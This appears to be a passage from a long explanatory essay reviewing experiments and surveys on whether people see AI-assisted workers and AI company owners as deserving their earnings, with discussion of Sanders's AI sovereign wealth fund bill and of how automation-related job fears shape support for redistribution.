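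Participants destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so some people will destroy a stranger's earnings for no obvious reason. The share rose to 14 per cent for workers who used AI on one grid, 25 per cent for three grids and 36 per cent for all five. Half the participants destroyed a fifth of the bonus or less when workers used AI on all five grids, so a harsher minority raised the average.

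All the workers they judged had earned the full £1, so AI users had not earned more than anyone else. They had not broken a rule, because the experimenters had offered them the button. The result suggests that many people object to reward without effort even when it does not create a pay gap. It does not show how they would react if AI users earned more. It also may not apply to other kinds of work, because counting emojis is a dull task in which effort is nearly all a worker contributes.

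Niszczota and Grützner also had some workers report their own AI use. Those who said they had used none lost 11.5 per cent of their bonus, compared with 9.7 per cent for workers whom the researchers had observed using none. Those who admitted using it on every grid lost 32 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for those observed doing so. Both differences are small, but they mean that people may not believe a worker who truthfully denies using AI.

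Many workers would rather not say that they use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on how people judge colleagues who use it. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone about the tool. If Anna hides her use of AI, her colleagues will probably attribute her 30 reports to talent or hard work and think she earned the $300. Secrecy could therefore make people more accepting of pay gaps caused by AI.

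### From one worker's pay to the distribution of income

People seem to react less strongly when they judge incomes in general. Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, had 750 participants choose the distribution of income they preferred. Participants chose more equal distributions when AI use could explain the starting gap than when it could not. Vesely and Amaris call the shift "not dramatic" and conclude that it does not, on its own, warrant a fundamental restructuring of redistributive policies.

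The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. They also tested whether people's experience with AI, expectations of its economic effects or political preferences changed the shift. Those tests were exploratory, so the evidence on who reacts most strongly is only suggestive. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more or less generous when real money is involved.

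People can penalize workers heavily for using AI while changing their views on distribution only modestly. A manager who thinks AI made a designer's work easy can pay her less without believing that the government should tax designers more. The AI penalty is therefore weak evidence that voters will support redistribution from workers who use AI well to workers who do not.

*Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work* (Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2025) adapts an impartial spectator experiment by Almås and colleagues to work done with AI. It presents the design and predictions, but no results. British workers either count the zeros in a grid of numbers, a routine task, or write a very short children's story about an adventure in space, a creative one. Only some have a chatbot. The better performer in each pair initially gets €6 and the other gets nothing, and a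 spectator then decides how to divide the money. If the workers had a chatbot, the spectator also learns which of them relied on it more before deciding.

Counting gives an objective score, but somebody has to judge the stories. In some versions people rate them, and in others an AI system does, which makes six versions in all. Campigotto and colleagues predict that:

- AI will not change how much inequality spectators accept in the routine task, because they will see it as a useful tool.
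- Spectators will accept less inequality in the creative task when workers had AI, because they will see its use as a form of cheating.
- They will accept even less when an AI system rated the stories.

The emoji experiment casts doubt on the prediction about routine work, because counting emojis is nearly the same task as counting zeros, and participants in that experiment paid to punish AI users. However, they could only destroy money, while spectators in this study can give it to the other worker. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because a study can miss a real difference if its sample is too small.

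Both workers in a pair have the same access to the chatbot, and the winner may be the one who relied on it more or the one who relied on it less. A spectator who dislikes AI might take money from a winner who used it heavily and leave more with a winner who hardly used it. Averaging the two cases could hide both reactions, so the researchers will need to report them separately.

### When people accept AI as a tool

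The prediction about routine work has some support. In the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,006 participants judged candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. According to Dolan, the penalty disappeared when the digital task clearly suited AI, and participants rated AI users as a slightly better fit for it than other candidates.

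In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, psychologists at the University of Kent similarly found that people criticised the use of AI for writing code or organising schedules far less than its use for social tasks, which they took as a sign that the person cared less.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical code and varied only whether they were told that the engineer had used AI to write it. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the penalty was greater for women and older workers.

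The results may differ because the participants were deciding different things. Someone hiring for a future task wants a lot of good work, which AI may help the candidate produce, while someone paying for finished work has to decide how much of it the worker was responsible for. AI is also well suited to producing ads and social media posts, yet Kim and colleagues found large cuts in pay for both.

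Some employers pay extra for AI skills. Campigotto and colleagues cite research on British job advertisements in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, in which AI skills raised pay more than a master's degree did, and only a PhD raised it more. A worker can therefore earn a higher salary for her AI skills and still get less credit for a particular piece of work she did with AI. If most of the money comes through salaries, this penalty will do little to narrow the gap between Anna and Ben.

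### Whether the penalty will fade

People who use AI themselves judge other users less harshly. In the emoji experiment, regular AI users increased their punishment less steeply as a worker's reliance on AI grew. In the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 participants chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose the daily users.

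If using AI makes people more tolerant of it, the penalty should shrink as use spreads. But these experiments did not assign anyone to use AI, and users may be more tolerant because people who disapprove of AI avoid it. In that case, we could learn little from today's users about how reluctant colleagues will judge others once their employers make them use AI. Niszczota and Grützner also found that people who knew more about AI, or were keener on technology in general, did not punish less steeply.

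Being judged for using AI did not make workers more lenient towards others who used it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on image concerns at work, brought these workers back to rate 20 real people from profiles showing each person's accuracy and reliance on AI. The workers earned more if their ratings matched how many answers those people got right in a second job, and they still marked down people who had relied more on AI. Because they were paid to predict performance, they may have been guessing at ability rather than punishing anyone.

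Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 45 per cent of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. Most workers therefore still use AI rarely or never at work, and this group tends to judge AI users more harshly.

Once nearly everyone uses AI, people will learn little about a worker from the fact that he or she uses it. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that observers also respond to what the work achieves, and that this will matter more as AI use becomes ordinary. Anna's colleagues might then compare her with Ben as they would any two workers with the same equipment, and attribute her extra reports to skill. The experiments on luck and merit suggest that they would then accept a large pay gap.

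But familiarity may remove only part of the penalty. Colleagues could stop seeing AI use as laziness and still doubt that the work was the worker's own. That doubt could grow as AI systems take over whole tasks and leave workers less of the core contribution to claim. Kim and colleagues' finding about creative control suggests that workers who set the direction and make the main decisions would keep most of their credit, while those who mainly pass on the system's output would not.

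The workers who would gain most if the penalty faded are often already advantaged. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 per cent of American workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Some of these workers may finish earlier instead of earning more. But if they use the time to raise their earnings, the public may find it hard to tell how much of the pay gap comes from skill with AI and how much from advantages these workers already had.

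## Whether the owners of AI are seen as deserving their wealth

The owner of an AI company may do no work on the day her fortune grows, whereas even a colleague who doubts that Anna earned her $300 must admit that she spent the day producing reports. According to Forbes figures published by Monitor, each of Anthropic's seven founders gained about $14.3 billion in twelve months. A founder who worked 3,000 hours that year would have made nearly $4.8 million an hour, which few people would attribute to effort alone. The money came mainly from investors deciding that the company was worth more.

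Income from ownership is harder to justify by merit than wages are. Pay normally stops when the work stops, but capital income can keep growing without any further work by the owner. Someone who puts $1 million into shares that rise by 10 per cent a year has almost $2.6 million after ten years, whether or not she works during that time.

The left-wing American policy writer Matt Bruenig argues in *Desert and Capitalism Again* that no account of merit covers income from capital. He accepts that productivity is a plausible reason to pay one worker more than another, but denies that it justifies this income. He quotes the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote that "owning capital is not a productive activity", however productive the capital itself may be.

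The distinction between income from work and income from ownership is less clear for founders, because their shares are partly delayed pay for years of work. An investor who bought shares recently can't justify her gains this way, even if her shares rose by the same percentage.

### Work and investment on equal terms

*On the relative deservingness of capital and labor* (Schneider, Valero and Weber, 2026) reports an October 2021 survey in which 558 Americans compared a dollar earned from work with a dollar earned from investing. The most common answer was that the dollar from work was more deserved, though many people thought the two were equally deserved. Schneider, Valero and Weber point out that such answers are hard to interpret, because people may think less of investment income either because they think investors are rich or dishonest or because they think less of investing itself.

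To separate these reasons, the three economists designed an impartial spectator experiment. In June 2021 they paid 1,606 American online workers $1.20 each for six minutes of moving sliders on a screen. They then put them in pairs and randomly made one person in each pair a worker and the other an investor. The worker could do up to three more blocks of slider work, each lasting two minutes. The investor could put in up to three blocks of 40 cents, which was what she had earned in two minutes. The pair's joint project then earned

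revenue = $2.50 × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is the number of blocks the investor put in and L is the number the worker put in. α is the productivity of the investment relative to the work, which the researchers set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If α was 0.5 and each person put in two blocks, the project earned $5.

Another 803 Americans, broadly representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity, acted as spectators. Each spectator divided the revenue for all 27 combinations of blocks and productivity that earned any money. The spectator's pair then received the split she had chosen for its combination.

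A spectator who thinks work and investment are equally deserving would treat a worker the same as an investor in the same position, so she would give each side half on average over the 27 cases. This is true whether she prefers equal shares, rewards how much each person put in, or pays according to productivity. Any other average would show a preference for work or for investment.

| | United States | Switzerland |
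|---|---|---|
| Spectators | 803 | 1,109 |
| Average share given to the worker | 52% | 55.6% |
| Spectators who favoured the worker overall | 64% | 70% |

On a $5 project, the average American spectator gave the worker $2.60 and the investor $2.40. The 20-cent difference is small but statistically clear. Spectators disagreed a lot, with 36 per cent favouring the investor. Republicans and Democrats did not differ reliably in how much they favoured the worker.

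American spectators who gave more to workers were also more likely to want higher taxes on investment income than on wages. The link was modest: each standard deviation of preference for the worker went with about 0.13 standard deviations more support. Four months later, in a survey designed to look unrelated, the link was 0.09 and could have been due to chance. The preference was not reliably linked to support for higher taxes on millionaires. A campaign against untaxed capital gains may therefore attract somewhat different people from a campaign against billionaires.

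In Switzerland, the researchers could compare the experiment with a real vote. On 26 September 2021, weeks after the Swiss spectators made their choices, the country voted on whether to tax capital income above a threshold at 1.5 times the rate on wages. The campaign behind the proposal suggested a threshold of 100,000 Swiss francs, and the extra revenue would have funded tax cuts on low and middle wages. Spectators who gave more to the worker were more likely to donate to the campaign and to report afterwards that they had voted for the proposal.

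The proposal still lost, with 35.1 per cent in favour. Of the spectators who favoured the worker and voted, 55.1 per cent said they had voted against it. In a later survey, Swiss respondents expected a tax on capital to hurt investment more than a tax on wages would. People who expected taxing capital to have good effects on investment, unemployment and their own finances were more likely to support it. The preference for work over investment came 13th when the researchers ranked 33 possible influences on support for the proposal. Voters can think that owners deserve less than workers and still reject a tax on owners because they fear it will hurt the economy.

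Schneider and colleagues name AI as a subject for future experiments of this kind. In their experiment, the investor earned all the money she invested by doing the same work as the worker, so the design leaves out most of what people dispute about AI fortunes, such as luck, inheritance, risk, market power and their size. Some of these would lower the owner's share, and others, such as risk, might raise it.

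### One billionaire or many

People also judge owners differently depending on whether they are thinking of one or all of them. Ohio State University's *How inequality is expressed matters for policy views* (2021) summarises eight related studies in which the marketing professor Jesse Walker and the psychologists Stephanie Tepper and Thomas Gilovich showed this. In one study, 201 people read that chief executives' pay had risen from 48 to 372 times the average worker's. Some read this about the heads of the 350 largest American companies, and others about the head of just one, Avnet. Those who read about Avnet's chief executive thought the ratio should be significantly higher than the others did.

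*People think that individual billionaires are more deserving than "the rich"* (Reynolds, 2021) describes another study, in which participants learned either the average wealth of the 25 richest Americans or the wealth of one of them. They learned nothing about who these people were or how they had become rich. Participants who read about one person were more likely to attribute the wealth to that person's own qualities and thought it was more fairly obtained. Those who read about the group were only marginally more in favour of a wealth tax.

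A clearer effect on policy views came from a study that used a Forbes magazine cover. Half the participants saw seven billionaires on the cover and half saw only one of them. Those who saw all seven wrote angrier comments, gave less credit to talent and hard work, and were more in favour of an inheritance tax.

Walker and his colleagues suggest that people hold a stereotype of the rich, and that any particular rich person seems not to fit it. But they removed five well-known billionaires, including Bill Gates and Oprah Winfrey, from the cover so that existing opinions would not affect the results. Many AI owners are famous, and people who already dislike Elon Musk may not judge him more kindly when he is shown alone. The finding probably applies better to founders the public doesn't yet know.

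What people learn about a rich person's character also affects whether they think the wealth is deserved. *Where Does the Money Come From*, a study of how people see high-status groups, found that humanizing the rich weakens support for redistribution. In Columbia Business School's *Do Wealthy People Deserve to Be Rich*, the psychologist Shai Davidai says that people who hear that a rich person is frugal or gives to charity infer that he also worked hard. Founders who give away part of their fortunes may therefore make the rest look better earned, although in the experiment by Brunetti and colleagues, only poor participants were more lenient toward entrepreneurs who donated.

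### Unfairness or envy

Defenders of large fortunes often say that envy motivates calls to tax those fortunes. *Politics of Envy* (2026), a paper by Jasper Neerdaels, Lisa Blatz and Jan Crusius in the Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, tested this claim by looking at malicious envy, the hostile wish to see a better-off person lose an advantage.

*Left-leaning support for redistribution stems from perceived unfairness rather than malicious envy* (Dolan, 2026) describes four studies with just over 4,000 participants in all. The first two surveyed 400 and 793 American adults. Left-leaning people were less likely to believe that society rewards merit, and people who doubted this were much more likely to support redistribution. Envy did not predict support for redistribution once the researchers accounted for belief in merit. The fourth study found a similar pattern among 2,183 Germans,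 using survey measures of their politics, envy and beliefs about merit taken at different times over several years.

The third study is better evidence of cause because it was an experiment. In it, 794 Americans read about Alex, one of the wealthiest people in a village, and said how much they supported taking some of his money to help poorer villagers. Left-leaning participants who weren't told how Alex had become rich tended to assume that he had not earned the money, and they supported taking more of it. Those who read that he had worked very hard and fully deserved his wealth thought him more deserving and felt less envy, and their support for taking his money was the same as everyone else's.

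Participants may have agreed that Alex deserved his money because they had just read that he did. The village was also imaginary, and people tend to judge a single person like Alex more kindly than a class. The experiment did not include a version in which he got rich by luck or by exploiting others, so it cannot show whether conservatives would change their minds as readily as left-leaning participants did.

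If the result carries over to AI, much of the political disagreement about its owners is over how they made their money. In that case, accusations of envy will not persuade people who support taxing the owners, but evidence that the owners earned their money might.

### The case for the founders

People who defend AI fortunes say that the founders took risks, showed unusual skill and created something valuable. In *Wages of Abstinence and Risk* (2015), Bruenig disputes the claim about risk. He argues that two investors can take identical risks and receive very different returns, so the one who does well deserves her gain no more than a lottery winner does. On this view, risk alone did not earn successful AI founders their fortunes, because founders whose companies failed took the same risk.

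The public may see AI founders' wealth as deserved even when luck contributed to it. *Legitimate Wealth*, an article on how newspapers portray rich business owners, cites research in which people say that both hard work and risk-taking help make wealth deserved. Cappelen and colleagues found that people object much less to inequality caused by luck when merit also plays a part, and an AI founder can nearly always point to some skill. The 2026 experiments from the Norwegian School of Economics suggest that the public would also accept the wealth of a founder who only narrowly outperformed her rivals.

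Creating value is a less persuasive claim to wealth. In Schneider and colleagues' American study, spectators' choices were consistent with giving about 55 per cent weight to how much each person had put in, 43 per cent to equal shares and 2 per cent to productivity. Brunetti and colleagues' participants likewise took about as much money from entrepreneurs whose firms had many employees or patents as from other entrepreneurs. Neither experiment perfectly matches a founder's situation; Schneider and colleagues, for instance, set productivity at random. But both suggest that the owners of an AI company would not seem much more deserving just because it raised the whole country's output.

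Founders also have an advantage because AI fortunes are too recent for many people to have inherited them. *Legitimate Wealth* cites German research in which people were less keen to tax large fortunes that came from work than those that came from inheritance, marriage or a lottery. But in the experiment by Brunetti and colleagues, it barely mattered whether an entrepreneur had founded or inherited the firm. Participants were judging someone who ran a business and had an income from it, so they may have seen even an heir as working. The origin of a fortune probably matters more when people think the owner simply holds it.

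### The case from collective knowledge

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argues that other people supplied much of what AI founders sold, a claim that does not depend on the founders being lazy or lucky. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release of 18 June 2026, he says that AI rests on humanity's shared knowledge and on what tens of millions of people have created. He told reporters that every tweet, email and article people write is part of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. In his bill, he lists books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research among the sources, and accuses a small number of "oligarchs" of having essentially stolen creative work without permission or payment.

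Sanders's summary of the bill also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge" and learnings of humanity. Both sides therefore seem to accept that the material came from other people, but they disagree about whether AI companies owe anything for using it.

The public would correspond to a third, unpaid contributor in Schneider and colleagues' experiment. Most spectators in that experiment gave considerable weight to how much each person had contributed, so a public that saw itself this way might well want a share of the wealth. Nobody has tested a version in which a contributor's work is taken without asking.

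Other evidence suggests that many people would overlook this contribution. Andre's spectators rewarded workers for what they had done and mostly ignored the circumstances that had helped or hindered them. Shared knowledge is one such circumstance. Every founder could draw on it, including those who failed, and each person contributed only a tiny part of it. Defenders of the founders can also object that novelists and engineers learn from earlier work without owing the public half of what they earn. Sanders would have to answer that AI companies copied the material itself, on an enormous scale, and now sell products that compete with the people who made it.

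His argument also implies that Kenyans and Koreans have a claim if AI draws on everything humanity has written, but his bill would pay only people in the United States.

### Half the stock

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would create a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or cash dividends. AI companies would finance it through a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in shares. A tax on profits would raise little from unprofitable companies. Sanders told the Senate on 1 June that the stock was "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

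A company would pay by issuing new shares to the government until the government held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. A founder who owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent, and if the company's total value stayed the same, a stake worth $15.5 billion would fall to $7.75 billion. Whenever the company later issued shares to anyone else, including its own staff, it would owe the government the same number.

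The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so an unprofitable company could still owe half its stock. AI business here includes data centres, computer chips, advanced robotics and the development or sale of models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part, and the government would own half of that part only.

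A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not hold a stake in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years. The commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the other shareholders' profits, and nobody could sue them for it.

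Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would distribute 5 per cent of its value a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. But the bill lets Congress decide how to spend the money, and Congress could put some or all of it into health care, education or housing instead of cheques. The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. The cash would presumably have to come from dividends, and fast-growing companies often pay none.

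### The objections

About seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of this kind in a June survey. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, but reported that the general idea of sharing AI profits has supporters in the industry and in both parties. Sanders cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as allies, but the passages he quotes from them support public funds or government cheques, not handing over half their stock.

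Libertarians object to the bill mainly on grounds of property rights. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes it as a socialist plan for government ownership that would also create "an entirely new regulatory regime". On this view, the shares belong to the people who founded, financed and worked for the companies, and the government would be taking half of them without paying. Sanders replies in effect that the companies took something first. The libertarians in Almås and colleagues' experiment accepted even inequality created by a lottery, so people like them would probably oppose the bill however the founders got rich. Some of the shares are also pay for employees' work, which doesn't fit easily with an argument that is otherwise about owners.

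Critics also worry that the tax would harm competition and investment. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns in *An End to AI Competition* that it would probably reach well beyond the leading firms, and that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Companies near the tax's threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing or to sell themselves to a competitor, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Investors who expected a start-up to cross the threshold would pay less for its shares from the beginning. Nobody knows how much investment this would prevent, but the Swiss vote suggests that fear of losing investment could matter more to voters than whether the owners deserve their money.

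The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's goals but expect government ownership to undermine them. A government that owns half of Nvidia gains when the company's value rises, so it has a reason to loosen regulations, promote chip sales and tolerate the exploitation of workers. They argue that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which holds large stakes in oil companies, has not made those companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back the government's climate policy. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to government ownership because they expect favourable policies worth more than the stock they would give up.

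The bill tries to prevent this by letting the government's directors put safety or workers ahead of profit, but the public would still have a stake in the share price. If the fund lost a tenth of its value, the yearly payout would fall by about $100 a person, and voters who had come to rely on the money might well side with the companies. According to the bill's summary, companies rather than the government would bear any losses, but payouts would still fall if the fund shrank.

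Sanders and Schneier would pursue the two goals separately. They would share the wealth by taxing AI companies, for instance through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, or a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI systems process. They want to influence the technology through an "AI public option", meaning models that public institutions build and run and that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss universities and public servants built on public supercomputers. It performs worse than the leading commercial models, but Sanders and Schneier rate it far ahead on transparency and sustainability.

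Under the proposal to tax electricity, nobody has to decide whether a founder deserves her fortune, an advantage its proponents do not mention. But the tax would leave most of that fortune in place. Companies could pass the cost on to customers, and the public would not get any share of a rising stock price.

In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, says that government ownership of AI stock would not by itself make the companies pay for the harm their products do to workers. The government would still have to agree on how to use the income. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has made 30 investments worth $27 billion in companies in other industries, and the income goes to the government without any specific purpose.

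### Telling people who owns the gains

The arguments over the bill assume that people know that AI can make capital more valuable and that relatively few people own much of it. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) designed an experiment at Cornell University to find out what happens when people learn this. They planned to survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June. Near the end, half of the participants would read that economists believe AI may increase the returns to owning assets such as shares, patents and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of them. The other half would read nothing. Everyone would then answer questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital.

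Earlier in the survey, each participant would also watch one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. Some participants would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. The three videos, two versions of the information about capital and two versions of the wording make twelve groups of about 125 people. The main comparison here has about 750 people on each side.

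Earlier research is mixed. Walker and his colleagues' studies suggest that drawing attention to the wealthy as a group should make people less tolerant of their gains. But in Kris-Stella Trump's experiment, learning the true size of the income gap led people to prefer a larger one. The statement about capital also leaves out how the owners got their assets, so a participant who thinks they earned them could believe it and still oppose higher taxes.

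The registration lists no results. When they appear, they will be harder to interpret because Sanders introduced his bill two days after the survey was due to start. Participants who had seen the news, including some in the half that was supposed to read nothing about who owns AI, would already have heard that a few people own most of it.

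## How job loss to AI changes views on redistribution

Voters may change their views on taxes more if AI takes their job, or a neighbour's, than if they hear that a few people own most of AI. Researchers have two main explanations for why job loss would increase support for redistribution. The fairness explanation is that people want to help displaced workers because the workers are not to blame for losing their jobs to machines. The insurance explanation is that people support help because they might need it themselves.

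### Helping others or insuring oneself

Suppose every worker pays $2,000 in tax, and anyone who loses a job to AI receives $20,000. A worker who cares only about her own money gains on average if her chance of losing her job to AI is above 10 per cent. If she dislikes risk, she may accept the deal at a somewhat lower chance, as people do when they insure a house against fire. A worker whose chance is 1 per cent pays $2,000 for an expected payout of $200, so the insurance account predicts that she will oppose the scheme.

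In the fairness account, as in Weiner's theory, a person considers whether displaced workers could have avoided losing their jobs. She supports redistribution to them if she thinks they couldn't have, whatever her own chance of losing her job to AI.

The two accounts therefore make different predictions about workers exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks. Exposure can threaten these workers if AI replaces them, or help them if it makes them more productive.

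| Worker | Insurance account | Fairness account |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, and afraid of losing her job | Wants more redistribution | Wants more if she thinks displaced workers are blameless |
| Exposed, and expecting to earn more | Wants less | Wants more if she thinks displaced workers are blameless |
| Not exposed | Does not change her view | Wants more if she thinks displaced workers are blameless |

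Support for redistribution among workers whose jobs are not exposed to AI does not prove that they are motivated by fairness, because mass unemployment could harm them too. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites research in which fear of crime made rich people in very unequal regions more supportive of redistribution than rich people elsewhere.

### Workers who learn their own risk

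The best evidence for the insurance account comes from Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023). In March and April 2022, they asked 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI in the next ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. The study is now dated because ChatGPT came out that November, and most participants had probably never used a chatbot that could do part of their job.

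Workers who were more afraid of losing their jobs wanted more redistribution. Those who saw no risk to their job wanted an average income tax rate below 15 per cent, while those certain of losing it wanted a rate of about a third. But anxious workers may differ from confident ones in other ways, such as how easily they could learn a new job. Golin and Rauh therefore ran an experiment in which they told half the workers the average risk for their occupation and how it compared with their own estimate.

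surprise = risk the worker read about − risk the worker had estimated

A worker who guessed a 10 per cent risk and then read 45 per cent had a surprise of 35 percentage points, which counts as bad news. The occupational figures came from a 2020 survey that asked other workers to estimate their own risk, so they were opinions rather than forecasts. Golin and Rauh told some participants that the figures came from Oxford economists and others that they came from people in similar jobs, which made no clear difference.

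For every 100 points of surprise, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations. This score combined views on taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). On that estimate, a surprise of 35 points would raise support by only about 0.08. The effects were larger for workers who read that their risk was at least 50 points higher than they had thought:

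- Their preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points.
- Their stated likelihood of joining or staying in a union rose by 9.3 points.
- The share who considered inequality a problem rose by 10 points.
- They placed themselves further to the left, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Workers' plans to retrain or change occupation stayed the same. Those who feared for their jobs seem to have wanted protection from the government or a union more than a new career. These were only stated intentions, but Bottan and Preuss planned to record whether participants in their 2026 experiment opted in to training.

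If support for redistribution works like insurance, people who learn that they are safer than they thought should want less of it. Such good news had no systematic effect on the redistribution score, but support for spending on adult training and on income support for the poor fell by 0.25 standard deviations after very good news and rose by 0.29 after very bad news. The insurance account therefore explains the reaction to bad news better than the reaction to good news.

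The experiment also suggests that fear matters less than the survey answers imply. Workers certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on support for redistribution than workers who saw no risk, after controlling for occupation, earnings, personality and other traits. The effect of a 100-point surprise was about a quarter as large. Some of the gap may come from other traits of fearful workers. Some may also come from people not fully believing the number they read, in which case the experiment understates the effect of fear.

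Haslberger and colleagues report that, in a series of studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang also told people about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. Participants changed their beliefs about the risk but not their views on policy.

### Worry about everyone's jobs

People can worry about jobs in general without worrying about their own. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 3,066 Americans and 2,081 Germans in February and March 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and about 90 per cent expected it to affect social groups unequally, but only a little over a quarter were worried about losing their own job within five years.

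General and personal worry were very weakly correlated (below 0.1). Personal worry depended on factors such as whether people's work was routine and whether they had been unemployed. In the United States, general worry depended more on politics. Left-wing Americans were more concerned than right-wing Americans about unemployment (by 0.2 standard deviations) and inequality (by 0.5). Workers with the most to lose are therefore not necessarily those who worry most about society.

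Arntz and colleagues then gave some participants evidence from a study of robots in 17 rich countries. One group read that robots had not reduced total employment, which lowered their worry about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people. This news about inequality had little effect, probably because most people already believed it.

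This reassurance did not reduce support for government help across the board. The effect depended on what people had believed beforehand about technology and the value of human work:

- Optimists, who expected technology to make human work more valuable, wanted less government intervention.
- People who expected little change wanted slightly more.
- Pessimists worried less about unemployment but did not change their views on policy.

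The pessimists' reaction is evidence against any simple theory that fear of mass unemployment produces support for redistribution. Worries about people's own jobs and about inequality shifted mainly among the less pessimistic, the same group that changed its views on policy. That pattern fits both the insurance and fairness explanations, since worry about one's own job is a reason to want insurance, while worry about inequality is closer to a concern for fairness.

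More recent evidence suggests that people also respond to threats to their industry. *What is Work For?* (2026), an October study of about 5,700 people in four countries, found that some workers who thought AI was harming jobs in their industry wanted more redistribution. The link appeared among both workers who valued their work for its own sake and those who treated it more as a transaction. These are only associations, and workers who fear for their industry may be worried about their colleagues, themselves or both.

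### Whether the cause of a layoff matters

If people support displaced workers because they see automation as nobody's fault, learning that a machine took the job might increase their support. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, tested this on 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Everyone read a short news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20 per cent of its workers. One group's story gave no reason for the layoffs, while another's explained that the company was replacing workers with machines. A third group read the version about machines after learning that the World Bank ranked the American government among the most effective in the world.

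In Ladreit's study, naming automation as the cause of job loss had almost no effect on policy views. Support for retraining and financial help rose by 0.002 standard deviations, support for taxing and regulating firms rose by 0.03, and support for tariffs and immigration limits fell by 0.03. All three changes could easily be due to chance. Ladreit designed the study to detect effects of about 0.13, so it could have missed smaller ones.

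The null result doesn't refute the fairness account. Nearly 75 per cent of people who read about a layoff with no stated cause already supported retraining and financial help. They may have assumed that workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff are blameless, whatever the cause. If so, learning that machines were the cause would give them no further reason to support help. The experiment included no version in which the workers were at fault, so it cannot show how much support depends on their being blameless.

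Reading about automation also gave Ladreit's participants little reason to want insurance, because it made them more negative about how technology affects American workers but not about how it affects their own careers. Golin and Rauh told workers about their own occupation, which may be why they found an effect and Ladreit did not.

People can also feel sorry for the workers without thinking the firm did anything wrong. In Ladreit's study, reading about automation did not change how unfair people thought the layoffs were, but it raised the share who thought firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost from about 36 to 40 per cent. The other option was that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace.

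A firm's decision seems even fairer when customers gain from it. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a firm that was introducing a new computer-based technology. Some participants read only about lost jobs and wages. Others also read, in general terms, that the technology would create some jobs and might lower prices. A third group saw four tables with specific changes in prices, jobs and wages, which the researchers varied at random.

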